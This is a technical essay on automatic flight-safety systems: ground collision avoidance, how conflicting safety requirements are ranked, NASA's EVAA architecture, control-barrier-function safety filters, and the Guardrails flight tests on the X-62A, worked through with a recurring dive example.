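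A month earlier, another Taiwanese F-16V pilot had passed out, and his jet had fallen from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's radio calls woke him. Auto GCAS is meant for this kind of emergency. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to start installing it on two types of carrier jet.

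### Aircraft that cannot outclimb a mountain

A fighter has enough thrust to climb away from almost any terrain, so the F-16 needs only one recovery manoeuvre. A transport or a light aircraft may be unable to climb over a ridge ahead, but it can often turn away, especially if it is slow. The radius of a level turn grows with the square of speed. At a 45-degree bank, it is about 250 m at 50 m/s and about 4 km at 200 m/s.

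*Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) tested this idea for heavy aircraft. The software continuously predicted three escape paths in one version and five in another, including climbing turns to either side. It did not intervene while any path remained clear. When every path was predicted to hit the terrain, it flew the one with the longest time to impact, with a time margin so that the aircraft could still escape.

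Trombetta's team flew both versions in a Learjet against simulated mountains, so a mistake would not have been fatal. They compared the results with the best possible escape, which takes too long to calculate in flight. Trombetta concluded that three paths were enough, provided that all three included a climb. He also recommended that the software keep checking the terrain during the escape, because a turn can take the aircraft towards ground the software has not examined.

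Waiting until the last escape path is about to close gives the pilot as much time as possible, but it leaves no alternative if the prediction for that path is wrong. Hook and colleagues found such an error in a system for light aircraft. Its predictions were less accurate for left turns, and left-turning escapes avoided the ground in 96.6% of simulated cases, compared with 98.8% for right-turning ones. Extra paths don't help over flat ground, as in the dive example.

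### False alarms on ordinary flights

The same study, which the University of Tulsa carried out for the FAA, measured nuisance in a way that test flights cannot. Hook and colleagues used ADS-B signals, which aircraft broadcast about once a second to report their position, to reconstruct flights of Cessna 172s near Los Angeles between January and April 2021. They then checked when a collision avoidance system, part of NASA software that also manages other hazards, would have taken over.

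The data covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours. The system would have intervened 6,757 times, or about twice an hour, and at least once in 34% of the segments. Nearly all of these aircraft presumably landed safely without it. Most of the interventions would have occurred near runways, often when student pilots were practising repeated landings.

Landing is difficult to handle because the aircraft is supposed to descend to the ground. NASA's system did not intervene inside a rectangle around each known runway. In the March data, this exception cut interventions from 3,482 to 1,819. Many of the remaining interventions occurred just outside a rectangle. Larger rectangles would remove more false alarms but leave the aircraft unprotected over a wider area.

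The 34% figure is approximate. ADS-B does not include bank angle, so the team estimated it from the track without allowing for wind. Some altitudes in the data were plainly wrong. A few interventions were also justified, such as one during a practice emergency landing away from any runway.

In a separate test, the team simulated more than 60,000 emergencies, and the system prevented a crash in 98.45% of them. Many of the failures were at speeds close to the stall in steep mountains. Despite the high success rate, few pilots would tolerate two takeovers an hour. Most recoveries in the simulations cleared the ground by a comfortable distance, so the system could have waited longer before intervening, which might make takeovers less frequent.

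### A last-second recovery within the limits

Altunkaya and Özkol turn "aggressive and timely" into two conditions that a computer can check. The aircraft's closest approach to the terrain must equal the chosen buffer exactly:

minimum over the recovery of (aircraft height − terrain height) = buffer.

At least one control input, such as the pitch rate, must also stay at its permitted maximum from the start of the recovery until the aircraft is closest to the ground. A recovery started too early if it clears the ground by more than the buffer, and was too gentle if no input stayed at its maximum throughout that period.

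Their design does without the trajectory prediction that most systems use. Let b be the aircraft's height above the buffer. The software changes the pilot's command whenever it would violate

b″ + k₁b′ + k₀b ≥ 0,

where b′ is the rate of climb, b″ is the vertical acceleration, and k₁ and k₀ are constants. The condition allows a fast descent high up and demands an upward acceleration near the ground.

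The constants determine when the recovery starts and how hard the aircraft pulls. In the dive example with no buffer, b′ is −100 m/s and b″ is zero at first. With k₁ = 1 and k₀ = 0.25, the software intervenes at 400 m. It starts gently and later has to pull about 2.9 g, although a prompt 2.5 g pull from 376 m would have been enough. With k₁ = 2 and k₀ = 1, it doesn't intervene until 200 m, when even 3.5 g is too little. No single pair of constants suits every dive, so Altunkaya and Özkol adjust the condition to the aircraft's pitch, bank and airspeed, using settings they optimised beforehand.

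Another layer checks the resulting commands against limits on angle of attack, load factor and bank. The design is therefore directly relevant to the dive rule, since the same software has to avoid the ground and stay within the flight envelope. In simulations of an F-16, it avoided the ground in 849 of 850 random dives, and Altunkaya and Özkol report no nuisance interventions. One failure in 850 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6% for dives of this kind. The software has not yet been tested with the faulty sensors and outdated maps of a real aircraft.

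### The crashes this order accepts

If non-interference takes priority over rescue, some people will die whom a more sensitive system would have saved. The designers accepted this openly. Lyons and colleagues report that the goal was to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record, so at least 2% would still have happened.

For aircraft with pilots, the trade is probably right. Suppose a more sensitive system could prevent every such crash, but its false alarms led pilots to switch it off. If it were off in more than 2% of emergencies, it would save fewer people than the system that prevents 98% of crashes and stays on. Given how pilots treated the old warnings, it could easily be off more often than that. This assumes pilots would treat an automatic system the same way, and the published counts of saves don't include how often they turn it off.

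Lyons and colleagues worry that some pilots may fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them, perhaps using the arrowheads on the display to judge how low they can go. In AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, the test director, Tucker Hamilton, says the first objective is to do no harm.

The case for non-interference is weaker when nobody is aboard, because no pilot will lose patience and switch the system off. An unneeded pull-up still wastes time and fuel, and sometimes endangers other aircraft. The designers could reasonably accept more of these pull-ups in return for more rescues, but not two an hour near runways, because the aircraft would struggle to land.

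"Do no harm" is harder to apply to the dive. Altunkaya and Özkol take it to mean, among other things, that the recovery must not damage the structure, while FAA VAIL Project takes it to mean that the system must not make safety worse. The two definitions agree for an F-16 pulling 5 g. In the dive, an absolute ban on structural damage could rule out the 3 g pull and let the aircraft crash, but the second definition permits the pull because the aircraft would be less safe without it.

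## Ranking safety requirements that cannot all be met

Auto GCAS deals with one hazard, the ground. An aircraft flying without a pilot also has to avoid stalls, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, and a manoeuvre that avoids one of these hazards can lead to another. Its designers can rank the requirements beforehand to determine which one the software breaks when it cannot meet them all.

### Which warning comes first in a cockpit

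Airliner warning systems already use a ranking of this kind. One system warns of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can make an aircraft lose lift. The terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) issues an instruction to pull up when the ground is too close. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) issues an instruction to climb or descend when another aircraft is 15 to 35 seconds from its closest approach. TCAS could therefore call for a descent just as TAWS calls for a climb.

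The FAA's *AC 20-151C* (2017), its guidance on installing TCAS, puts windshear first, terrain second and traffic last. When a windshear or terrain warning sounds, TCAS stops giving commands and only shows where the other aircraft is, so the crew has one instruction to follow. Averaging a climb and a descent would produce level flight, which might avoid neither danger. The UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* gives the same order. Stall warnings also outrank TCAS because, as the FAA notes, a TCAS climb in a steep bank or with one engine out can bring the aircraft close to a stall.

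The FAA's *AC 25-23* (2000), on terrain warnings, generally calls for one alert at a time, with alerts that need immediate action first. The FAA does not explain each ranking, but most of the reasons are easy to guess. A stalled aircraft cannot carry out any other escape manoeuvre. The windshear warning at the top of the list sounds when the aircraft is already in the windshear. Terrain probably outranks traffic because the other aircraft can also move out of the way, and many TCAS alerts would end in a near miss rather than a collision even if nobody reacted.

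The order is harder to defend lower down the FAA's recommended list. A TCAS command to climb or descend is twentieth of 21 entries, below the routine callout that the aircraft is approaching the height at which the pilot must see the runway or abandon the landing. Few pilots would call that callout more urgent than a possible collision in half a minute. The list ranks types of alert, but the urgency of each type can vary from flight to flight. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, don't fully agree on the order. EASA's list leaves TCAS unnumbered and puts an engine failure callout above one of the terrain warnings.

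### One monitor for each hazard

A pilot can overrule a badly ordered warning, but an aircraft with nobody aboard acts on whichever one its software puts first. NASA built a system to make that choice, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), under Mark Skoog, who had worked on Auto GCAS. It works in five steps:

1. A separate monitor for each hazard predicts whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety boundary, such as a minimum distance from the ground.
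2. If it is, the monitor selects an escape manoeuvre and calculates how bad the consequence would be if the aircraft did not fly it. The weights for this calculation come from a shared set of "rules of behaviour".
3. A component called the Moral Compass compares the consequences and gives control to the monitor with the worst one.
4. Another component, the coupler, translates the manoeuvre into commands for the autopilot.
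5. When the danger has passed, control returns to the software flying the mission.

The Moral Compass only picks the largest of several numbers. The moral judgements are all in the rules of behaviour, which NASA leaves to a regulator or whoever else has authority over the flight.

In the Aviation Week podcast interview *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Skoog explains that NASA did not build one monitor to cover all hazards because it would have become as complex, and as hard to certify, as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to keep safe. In his early slides, *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*, each module has only one safety function. Engineers can then check each monitor separately, although they still have to check how the monitors interact.

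NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* ranks human safety above property, and property above the mission. The software may let a drone be damaged or destroyed to avoid a piloted aircraft. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* classes a collision with another aircraft as loss of life and a collision with the ground as loss of property, so avoiding traffic takes priority over avoiding terrain. Airliners use the reverse order because hitting the ground can kill everyone aboard, whereas a drone crash usually destroys only the drone. Using the airliner's order in a drone would put the drone's survival ahead of the lives of people in other aircraft.

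Skoog's slides also list, among the project's flight-test accomplishments, a conflict between three functions that could take control of the aircraft: route following, ground collision avoidance, and a geofence, which keeps an aircraft inside permitted airspace. The aircraft was following a route near a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone. Depending on the weights, the same software can send the drone into the zone or let it risk hitting the obstacle. The drone should enter the zone if hitting the obstacle would destroy it and entering the zone would only annoy people, but it should risk hitting the obstacle if the zone protects a crowd.

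Giving one monitor full control can cause a drone to avoid one hazard by steering into another. Suppose a drone can avoid another aircraft by turning left or right, and there is a hill on the left. The traffic monitor takes control because it guards against the worst consequence, but it has no data on the hill. The EVAA team did not integrate the monitors in the first version, so that it could study how they interacted. Skoog's diagram of the second version includes a list of non-viable manoeuvres, sorted by consequence, presumably to let the monitor in control avoid turning into the hill.

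### What NASA flew and what it only simulated

Flight tests of the first version began on a small drone in May 2017, after tests with the actual hardware connected to a simulator. Skoog's account of the obstacle conflict shows that control of the aircraft passed between functions in flight, but it doesn't show how reliably, because it gives no miss distances or number of runs.

For the second version, NASA planned to fly the HQ-90, a drone of roughly 100 to 120 pounds that takes off vertically and cruises on wings. The pandemic kept the team from completing the flight tests, so the team tested the software in simulators instead. NASA gives no figures for the results, but says the system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then under consideration for small drones. It also says the forced landing system, which picks a landing site after a failure, matched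 or outperformed a human pilot who keeps the drone in sight.

The forced landing result covers rural and wilderness areas, where there are few people to hit. The ranking matters most when the only open ground within reach is a playing field or a road, and the tests provide little evidence about that case.

*Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), the project's report, claims that the software resolved conflicts between several simultaneous hazards and could exceed human capabilities. The claim is plausible for speed, since a computer can compare eight consequences faster than a pilot can read a display. The University of Tulsa's study of the software covered only the ground collision monitor, and neither that study nor NASA's summaries give a success rate for conflicts between monitors.

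Warwick's *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* reports that NASA had delivered the software to several other agencies for possible use on military and civil aircraft. The title of NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Ends, Autonomy Research Ongoing* indicates that the project is over.

### Ranking whole plans

A drone can turn into a hill while avoiding another aircraft if its software ranks the alarms and acts only on the highest-ranked one. The software could instead compare complete plans, scoring each against every requirement. If left and right turns both avoid the aircraft but the left turn hits the hill, the right turn would then score better.

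A lexicographic order does this in the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter that differs. Let v₁(x) be how badly plan x violates the most important requirement, v₂(x) how badly it violates the next, and so on, with zero for full compliance. Plan x beats plan y if

vᵢ(x) < vᵢ(y) at the first i where the two differ.

A computer can find the best plan in stages. It first finds every plan with the lowest v₁, then searches those for the plans with the lowest v₂, and continues down the list.

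In the dive example, suppose ground clearance ranks first and peak load second. The vertical speed at impact measures how badly the aircraft violates the first requirement, and the load in excess of 2.5 g measures how badly it violates the second.

| Load factor held | Vertical speed at impact | Peak load above 2.5 g |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 g | 38 m/s | 0 |
| 2.6 g | 30 m/s | 0.1 g |
| 2.76 g | misses the ground | 0.26 g |
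| 3.0 g | misses the ground | 0.5 g |
| 3.5 g | misses the ground | 1.0 g |

The first stage eliminates every pull below about 2.755 g, and the second picks the gentlest pull that remains, so the aircraft pulls just over 2.75 g. If the requirements were ranked in the opposite order, the first stage would eliminate every pull above 2.5 g and the aircraft would crash.

This ranking needs no guard, so nobody has to write down a condition for "emergency". At 3,000 m the aircraft has many ways to miss the ground without exceeding 2.5 g, so the second requirement rules out any harder pull. The software still has to predict correctly whether each plan would hit the ground, which the guard also required.

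A ranking also selects a plan when no plan is good enough. If the 3.5 g cap ranks first and the dive starts at 200 m, no permitted pull can save the aircraft. The conditional rule is then impossible to satisfy, and the controller may do anything. The ranking selects the full 3.5 g pull, which reduces the vertical speed at impact to about 25 m/s, compared with 66 m/s for a 2.5 g pull. The slower impact is clearly better, although it might not save anybody in an airliner.

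However, the manoeuvre also depends on how the designer measures the requirements. If the second requirement is measured in g-seconds, the same order leads to the short 3.5 g pull, as does a budget in g-seconds.

### Searching for the least bad plan

Minimum-violation planning applies the same idea to requirements written in temporal logic, such as "always stay out of the no-fly zone". An ordinary planner fails if no plan satisfies all the requirements. In 2013, Jana Tumova and colleagues showed how to find the plan that violates them least. They measure the violation of a rule as roughly the amount of time one would have to cut from the plan for the rest to comply, so a flight that spends four seconds in the zone scores four.

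The planner turns each rule into a small state machine that tracks whether a plan has broken the rule so far. It combines these machines with a map of the aircraft's possible movements, so that each step of a route has a penalty for violations, and then searches for the route with the lowest total penalty. Each penalty is a list of numbers, one for each level of priority. The planner compares these lists lexicographically, so a lower level matters only when all higher levels are tied.

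Time spent breaking a rule is a sensible measure for the no-fly zone but a poor one for the ground, because a crash is almost instantaneous. It is also poor for peak load, since it treats 2.6 g and 3.5 g alike if they last equally long. For the dive, a designer would have to replace time with something like the vertical speed and peak load in the table. The search also grows quickly with each added rule or detail of the aircraft's motion, and the aircraft has less than a second to decide.

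### When a weighted sum chooses the crash

Many engineers would skip the ranking and add up penalties. Let P be the penalty for hitting the ground and w the penalty for each g of peak load above 2.5. From 300 m, the best recovery costs about 0.255w and the 2.5 g crash costs P. The controller therefore chooses the crash whenever

P < 0.255w.

No designer would knowingly choose such weights, but weights that work in one dive can fail in another. With P = 1 and w = 3, recovering from 300 m incurs a penalty of 0.77, which is less than P, so the aircraft survives. From 250 m it would have to pull 3.12 g, for a penalty of 1.86. That exceeds P, so the aircraft stays within its load limit and crashes.

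The mistake is even easier to make when penalties accumulate. Suppose the software penalises the excess load 100 times a second, but penalises a crash only once, by 100 points. The 5.9-second recovery from 300 m then incurs about 590 penalties of 0.255 points each, or 150 points in total. The crash penalty is therefore too low, even though it is far larger than any single penalty for excess load.

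The problem is easy to fix for these two requirements. If the cap limits the excess to 1 g, any P greater than w makes the peak-load version select the same pull as the ranking in every dive the aircraft can survive within the cap. Adding terms for fuel, noise or passenger comfort brings the problem back, because P must then exceed the largest total that all the lesser penalties could reach together. A lexicographic order avoids this, because a new requirement at the bottom can never affect the ones above it.

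### Small gains that outweigh large losses

The same property of a strict order can produce absurd results. Suppose the top requirement is to minimise the chance of hitting the ground. A 3.5 g pull clears the ground by more than a 3 g pull, so it makes a crash into the ground slightly less likely, and that slight difference outweighs any amount of structural damage. The aircraft would pull 3.5 g even at 3,000 m, and it would never land. Two probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so the lower requirements would have no effect.

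A weighted sum avoids giving up a large benefit for a very small gain in safety. Many people dislike weighing the risk of a crash against other benefits, but a regulator that allows flights to land has accepted some risk for some benefit.

A threshold keeps most of the advantages of a ranking. The designer could count the ground requirement as fully met once the predicted clearance reaches 30 m. The aircraft would then pull about 2.96 g from 300 m, and the load limit would be used to choose among all plans that clear the ground by at least 30 m. The threshold has to allow for altimeter errors and the time the load takes to build, which the 2.96 g figure leaves out.

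Treating small differences as ties does not work, although it looks like a similar fix. Suppose the software ignores differences in clearance of less than 10 m. Pulls of 2.8, 2.85 and 2.9 g clear the ground by about 7, 15 and 22 m. The 2.8 g pull ranks above 2.85 g, because the clearances count as equal and the load is lower, and 2.85 g ranks above 2.9 g for the same reason. But 2.9 g ranks above 2.8 g, because it clears the ground by 15 m more. Every pull therefore ranks below one of the others, and a controller that replans many times a second could keep switching between them.

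Designers can also group requirements of similar importance into tiers, rank the tiers, and use weights only within each tier. For an airliner, breaking up in the air and hitting the ground belong in the same tier, since either would probably kill everyone aboard. From 200 m, ranking the 3.5 g cap strictly first makes a crash certain. A shared tier lets designers weigh that crash against the chance that the wings fail at the 3.67 g needed to clear the ground, which is just below ultimate load. If that chance is one in ten, the harder pull is plainly better. But the chance is hard to estimate, because the requirement to withstand ultimate load for three seconds is pass or fail and gives no probability, and this pull would last nearly four seconds.

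### Choices that a partial order leaves open

All of these methods assume that the designer can rank every pair of requirements, but often nobody has a good basis for doing so. Andrea Censi and colleagues, then working on self-driving cars, introduced rulebooks for this situation in 2019. A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order, which means that some pairs of rules can be left unranked. A car's rulebook might rank avoiding pedestrians above both staying in lane and giving a smooth ride, without ranking the last two against each other.

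Each rule gives a plan a violation score, as before. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. If all the rules form a single ranked list, this is the lexicographic order. If no rule outranks another, x must do at least as well as y on every rule.

Suppose a no-fly zone lies ahead of the aircraft in the dive. A straight pull at 2.76 g clears the ground but enters the zone. Banking 20 degrees turns the aircraft by about 17 degrees during the recovery, enough to miss the zone, but it tilts the lift, so the pull has to rise to 2.93 g. The rulebook ranks avoiding the ground above both limiting peak load and avoiding the no-fly zone, but doesn't rank those two against each other. This ranking rules out the 2.5 g pull, which hits the ground. It also rules out a 3.5 g pull at the same bank, which adds load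 without improving anything the rules measure. It doesn't settle the choice between the 2.76 g and 2.93 g recoveries, because the first has a lower peak load and the second avoids the zone.

The software must choose a plan with 300 m to go. If the designers have not specified a tie-break, it will follow whichever plan the search found first, so a choice the designers thought too difficult to make will depend on an accidental detail of the code. It might also switch plans halfway through the recovery and lose height by rolling from one to the other. At a minimum, the software should stay with the plan it has started unless a higher-ranked rule requires a change.

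A simulation can list the cases that the order leaves undecided, and the designers can take them to somebody with the authority to decide them. Adding a priority between two unranked rules may settle an open comparison, but it never reverses one the rulebook had already decided. A team can therefore start with the priorities everybody accepts and add the contentious ones later.

### Who answers for the order

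The people who rank safety requirements have months to decide, so they cannot excuse a wrong choice by saying there was no time to think, as a pilot with two seconds to act can. Their ranking applies to every aircraft that carries the software, and it may determine whether a failing drone comes down on a road or a house.

Skoog argues that the authority responsible for an area should supply the rules of behaviour. In the Aviation Week interview, Graham Warwick describes a delivery drone that follows one set of rules over open country and adopts others, on privacy and noise, when it reaches Tulsa. This gives the choice to people who answer to the public, but it multiplies the testing. The second version of EVAA was designed for eight monitors, so 28 pairs could conflict, and changing the weights could alter the outcome of any of those conflicts. A city council is also unlikely to know how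 a small change to a noise weight would affect the risk of a collision.

The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), on cockpit alerts, offers a more modest model. It advises manufacturers to document the order of alerts within each category, with their reasons, and to include analyses and tests showing that delaying or suppressing an alert does no harm. If the manufacturer of an autonomous aircraft published a similar document, pilots, residents and insurers could object to an order before anyone died because of it. The manufacturer would also have to publish its thresholds and how it measures each violation, because "ground first, load second" describes both a 2.76 g recovery and one that begins at 3.5 g.

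## Filters that correct unsafe commands in flight

A safety filter corrects dangerous commands on their way to the control surfaces. Researchers flew one on a modified F-16 in 2024. Such a filter can easily rank two safety requirements without anyone having written the order down. If its last step limits every command to 2.5 g, the load limit takes priority over ground avoidance, whatever the earlier steps commanded.

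### From switching to correcting

Run-time assurance separates flying well from staying safe. A primary controller, which may be a pilot, an autopilot or a neural network, issues commands, and a simpler, trusted component changes them when they threaten safety. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this makes the safety case easier to check. Engineers don't have to verify the trusted component again when the primary controller becomes more complex or is updated, although they still need some confidence in the primary controller.

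The simplest design, called simplex, is a switch. When a monitor detects danger, it switches from the primary controller to a backup that flies a prepared manoeuvre, as Auto GCAS does. The change is abrupt. In a steady 30-degree dive, for example, the command jumps from 0.87 g to a full pull. Without hysteresis or a latch, control can also alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out the actuators that move the control surfaces.

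A filter can instead look for the safe command closest to the one the primary controller wanted. Many times a second, it solves the problem

minimise (u − u_desired)², subject to the safety conditions,

where u is the command. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The difficult part is writing safety conditions that make the filter act early enough.

### States from which the aircraft can still be saved

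An aircraft 300 m above the ground may already be unable to avoid hitting it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. They therefore distinguish states that break no limit now from states in which the vehicle can keep obeying its limits.

A set of states is control invariant if, from anywhere inside it, permitted commands can keep the aircraft inside it forever. In symbols, S is control invariant if there is a control law u = k(x), using only permitted commands, such that

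x(0) in S implies x(t) in S for all t ≥ 0.

The pull-up formula gives such a set for the dive. Let N be the highest load factor permitted and H the height. While the aircraft is descending, define

h = H − (V²/g) ln[(N − cos γ)/(N − 1)].

This is the height that would be left after a full pull at N, and the safe set contains the states where h is at least zero. The aircraft in the dive example is outside the set with N = 2.5, where h = −49 m, but inside it with N = 3.5, where h = 87 m. The guard in the dive rule therefore tests whether the aircraft has left the safe set for its normal limit.

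A control barrier function turns the set into a condition on commands. It is a function h that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, and for which some permitted command always satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h, such as α(h) = kh. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but at the edge it may not shrink at all. In the dive, the pull-up equations give

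dh/dt = −V |sin γ| (N − n)/(N − cos γ),

so a full pull at n = N keeps the margin constant. Rearranging the barrier condition gives the lowest load factor the filter will accept:

n ≥ N − k h (N − cos γ)/(V |sin γ|).

With N = 2.5 and k = 1 per second, the filter does not change a steady 30-degree dive until the aircraft reaches 449 m. If the aircraft were still diving at that angle, the filter would require 1.68 g at 399 m and 2.5 g at 349 m. A larger k makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

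### How Guardrails works

Few aircraft have a safe set that can be written as a one-line formula. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, a filter that does not need such a formula. It requires a model of the aircraft, a safety function and a backup manoeuvre.

The model has eight state variables: three angles, three position coordinates, roll rate and load factor. That is far too many for a grid-based reachability calculation like the one for emergency landings.

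The safety function is the minimum over all the constraints:

h(x) = min{h₁(x), h₂(x), …}.

One constraint might measure the aircraft's height above an altitude floor, and another its height below a ceiling. For a geofence, Singletary and colleagues converted distance into time to collision. The minimum of these values is negative if the aircraft breaks any constraint, so using the minimum gives no constraint priority.

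To find out whether the present state is safe, the software simulates the backup manoeuvre from that state for T seconds. It records the lowest value of h along the way and uses another function, h_b, to check that the manoeuvre ends in a state known to be safe. The result is

h_I(x) = min{h_b(x(T)), lowest h(x(t)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T}.

In the flight tests, the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which holds altitude and takes the aircraft away from a geofence. The safe end state was a completed turn.

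Finally, the software blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = exp(−β max{0, h_I}).

λ is 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control, and close to zero well inside it. The constant β determines how quickly control passes to or from the backup.

The table applies both kinds of filter to an aircraft whose controller keeps commanding a straight 30-degree dive. The backup here is a wings-level pull at 2.5 g, β is 0.01 per metre and k is 1 per second. Each row gives the command at one height, assuming the aircraft is still diving at 30 degrees.

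| Height | Margin h | λ | Blended command | Closest safe command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 649 m | 300 m | 0.05 | 0.95 g | 0.87 g |
| 549 m | 200 m | 0.14 | 1.09 g | 0.87 g |
| 449 m | 100 m | 0.37 | 1.47 g | 0.87 g |
| 399 m | 50 m | 0.61 | 1.86 g | 1.68 g |
| 349 m | 0 m | 1 | 2.5 g | 2.5 g |
| 300 m | −49 m | 1 | 2.5 g | none within 2.5 g |

Blending starts earlier, because the exponential never quite reaches zero. It also depends on the margin, not on the pilot's command. A pilot near the floor who pulls up harder than the backup manoeuvre therefore gets less than requested, whereas the quadratic program would leave that command alone. But blending takes much less computation, because it needs only the value of h_I. A quadratic program would also need to include how h_I changes with each of the eight quantities.

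The safe set also depends on the choice of backup. A level turn suits a geofence but would be a poor escape from a steep dive. At a 60-degree bank, only half of a 2.5 g pull flattens the path, and the aircraft would need about 1,750 m to level out, compared with 349 m with its wings level.

### Flights against a pilot trying to break the limits

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024. They completed all 14 test points in five flights, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to exceed the limits. The aircraft also relies on a safety pilot, who is always aboard to disengage the system under test, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*, an account of an earlier flight.

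One test limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled for far more. The software kept its commands within the range, but the measured load still exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. In the model, load factor approaches its commanded value smoothly without overshooting, but the real aircraft's response is more complicated. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the limit or using a better model of the response. The dive rule leaves a margin of 0.25 g below ultimate load for such overshoots.

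Another test set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then through the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. λ remained below 1 throughout the test, so the pilot always had some control.

While the pilot was pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down. As it sank, λ rose and the backup pushed it up. Then λ fell and the pilot pushed it down again. The team could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control near the floor, but preferred to leave the pilot more authority. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the floor. A larger β would delay the intervention, but λ would then change faster with height, which might worsen the bobbing.

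The last tests combined the floor, a geofence and the load limits. In one, the pilot banked 75 degrees towards the geofence while descending to the floor, and then pulled hard. Guardrails kept the aircraft out of the restricted airspace and let it pull up, but held the commanded load to 4 g. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes without crossing the floor or the geofence.

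Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The flights show that the method can run on a fast jet and withstand a hostile pilot. They are weaker evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the 14 test points were a random sample of dangerous situations, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%. The evaluation is also not independent, since Singletary runs 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety software.

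### A load limit that outranks the ground

The equations for Guardrails include the load limits among the safety functions. In flight, the team enforced these limits more simply, with a clamp that kept the commanded load factor between 0.2 g and 4 g. The clamp applied to both the pilot's commands and the backup manoeuvre.

This choice gave the load limit priority over the floor, so no part of the software could order more than 4 g, however close the aircraft came to the floor. In the combined test, the pilot asked for a harder pull at the floor and didn't get one. This did no harm because 4 g was enough and there was only air below the floor.

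With a 2.5 g clamp and a wings-level backup, the same design fails in the dive example. From 300 m, the simulated recovery passes 49 m below the ground, so h_I is negative and λ is 1. Guardrails would command a full 2.5 g pull-up, but the aircraft would still hit the ground because avoiding the crash takes 2.76 g, which the clamp doesn't allow.

A quadratic program with both limits as conditions would at least reveal the conflict. At 300 m, the barrier condition with k = 1 requires at least 3.3 g, and the load limit allows at most 2.5 g, so no command satisfies both. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) analyses the same problem for a small four-rotor drone. Its filter can test whether any permitted acceleration satisfies all the conditions before looking for the best one.

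That test could serve as the guard for the higher limit. With the barrier function above, the conditions become impossible to satisfy exactly when h falls below zero, which is when the aircraft can no longer recover at 2.5 g. A clamp can't signal this because it always returns a command.

A designer could also keep the clamp and simulate the backup twice, at 2.5 g and at 3.5 g. If the 2.5 g recovery clears the ground, the clamp stays where it is. If only the 3.5 g recovery does, the clamp rises and stays up until the aircraft is level. Unlike the pull-up formula, a simulation can include the time the aircraft takes to roll level and build up load.

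### Whether the aircraft would ever get there

A defender of the clamp could argue, largely correctly, that a working filter would have kept the aircraft out of this dive. If Guardrails had been active from the start, with a correct model and a wings-level backup, it would have taken full control by 349 m and recovered at 2.5 g. The filter keeps an aircraft that starts inside the safe set within it, where the aircraft can always avoid the ground without exceeding the load limit. This guarantee holds whatever the primary controller does, so a filter is attractive when nobody fully understands that controller.

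The exception therefore matters for an aircraft that is already outside the set. This can happen when the filter is engaged late. If it is switched on at 300 m, or takes over from a failed autopilot at that height, its guarantee never applied. A faulty altimeter that reads too high until the last moment can have the same effect.

A gust can push the aircraft out of the safe set. At 300 m and 200 m/s, the safe set for 2.5 g ends at a dive angle of about 28 degrees, so wake turbulence that steepened a 27-degree dive to 30 degrees would put the aircraft outside it. The set for 3.5 g extends to 36 degrees.

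The model may also be wrong. Suppose the filter assumes a speed of 200 m/s when the aircraft is flying at 210 m/s. At 349 m it commands a 2.5 g pull, which would just clear the ground at 200 m/s, but at 210 m/s the aircraft needs 2.66 g. Errors of this size are plausible because the Guardrails model leaves out wind and changes in speed, and some of the test flights involved rapid losses of speed. In a dive the aircraft is more likely to speed up, which makes the prediction too optimistic.

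A buffer in the safe set would absorb small errors and gusts, but the filter would intervene earlier. A large enough disturbance will still exceed any buffer. Letting the aircraft slightly exceed its g limit is most useful in these cases, since the aircraft in the wrong-speed example needs only 0.16 g more than its limit.

### Limits that change with speed

Autenrieb's filter has a load limit that varies in flight. He converts the limits of the V-n diagram into limits on angle of attack. The stall limit is the same angle at every speed, but the structural limit shrinks with the square of speed, because a faster wing makes more lift at the same angle. The filter enforces whichever limit is stricter.

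The aircraft in the dive example stalls at 100 m/s in level flight. If lift is proportional to the angle measured from the point of zero lift, the aircraft reaches 2.5 g at about 63% of its stall angle at 200 m/s, and at 40% at 250 m/s. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses the same conversion as part of the "do no harm" requirement for a ground collision system. The conversion assumes that the wings are level.

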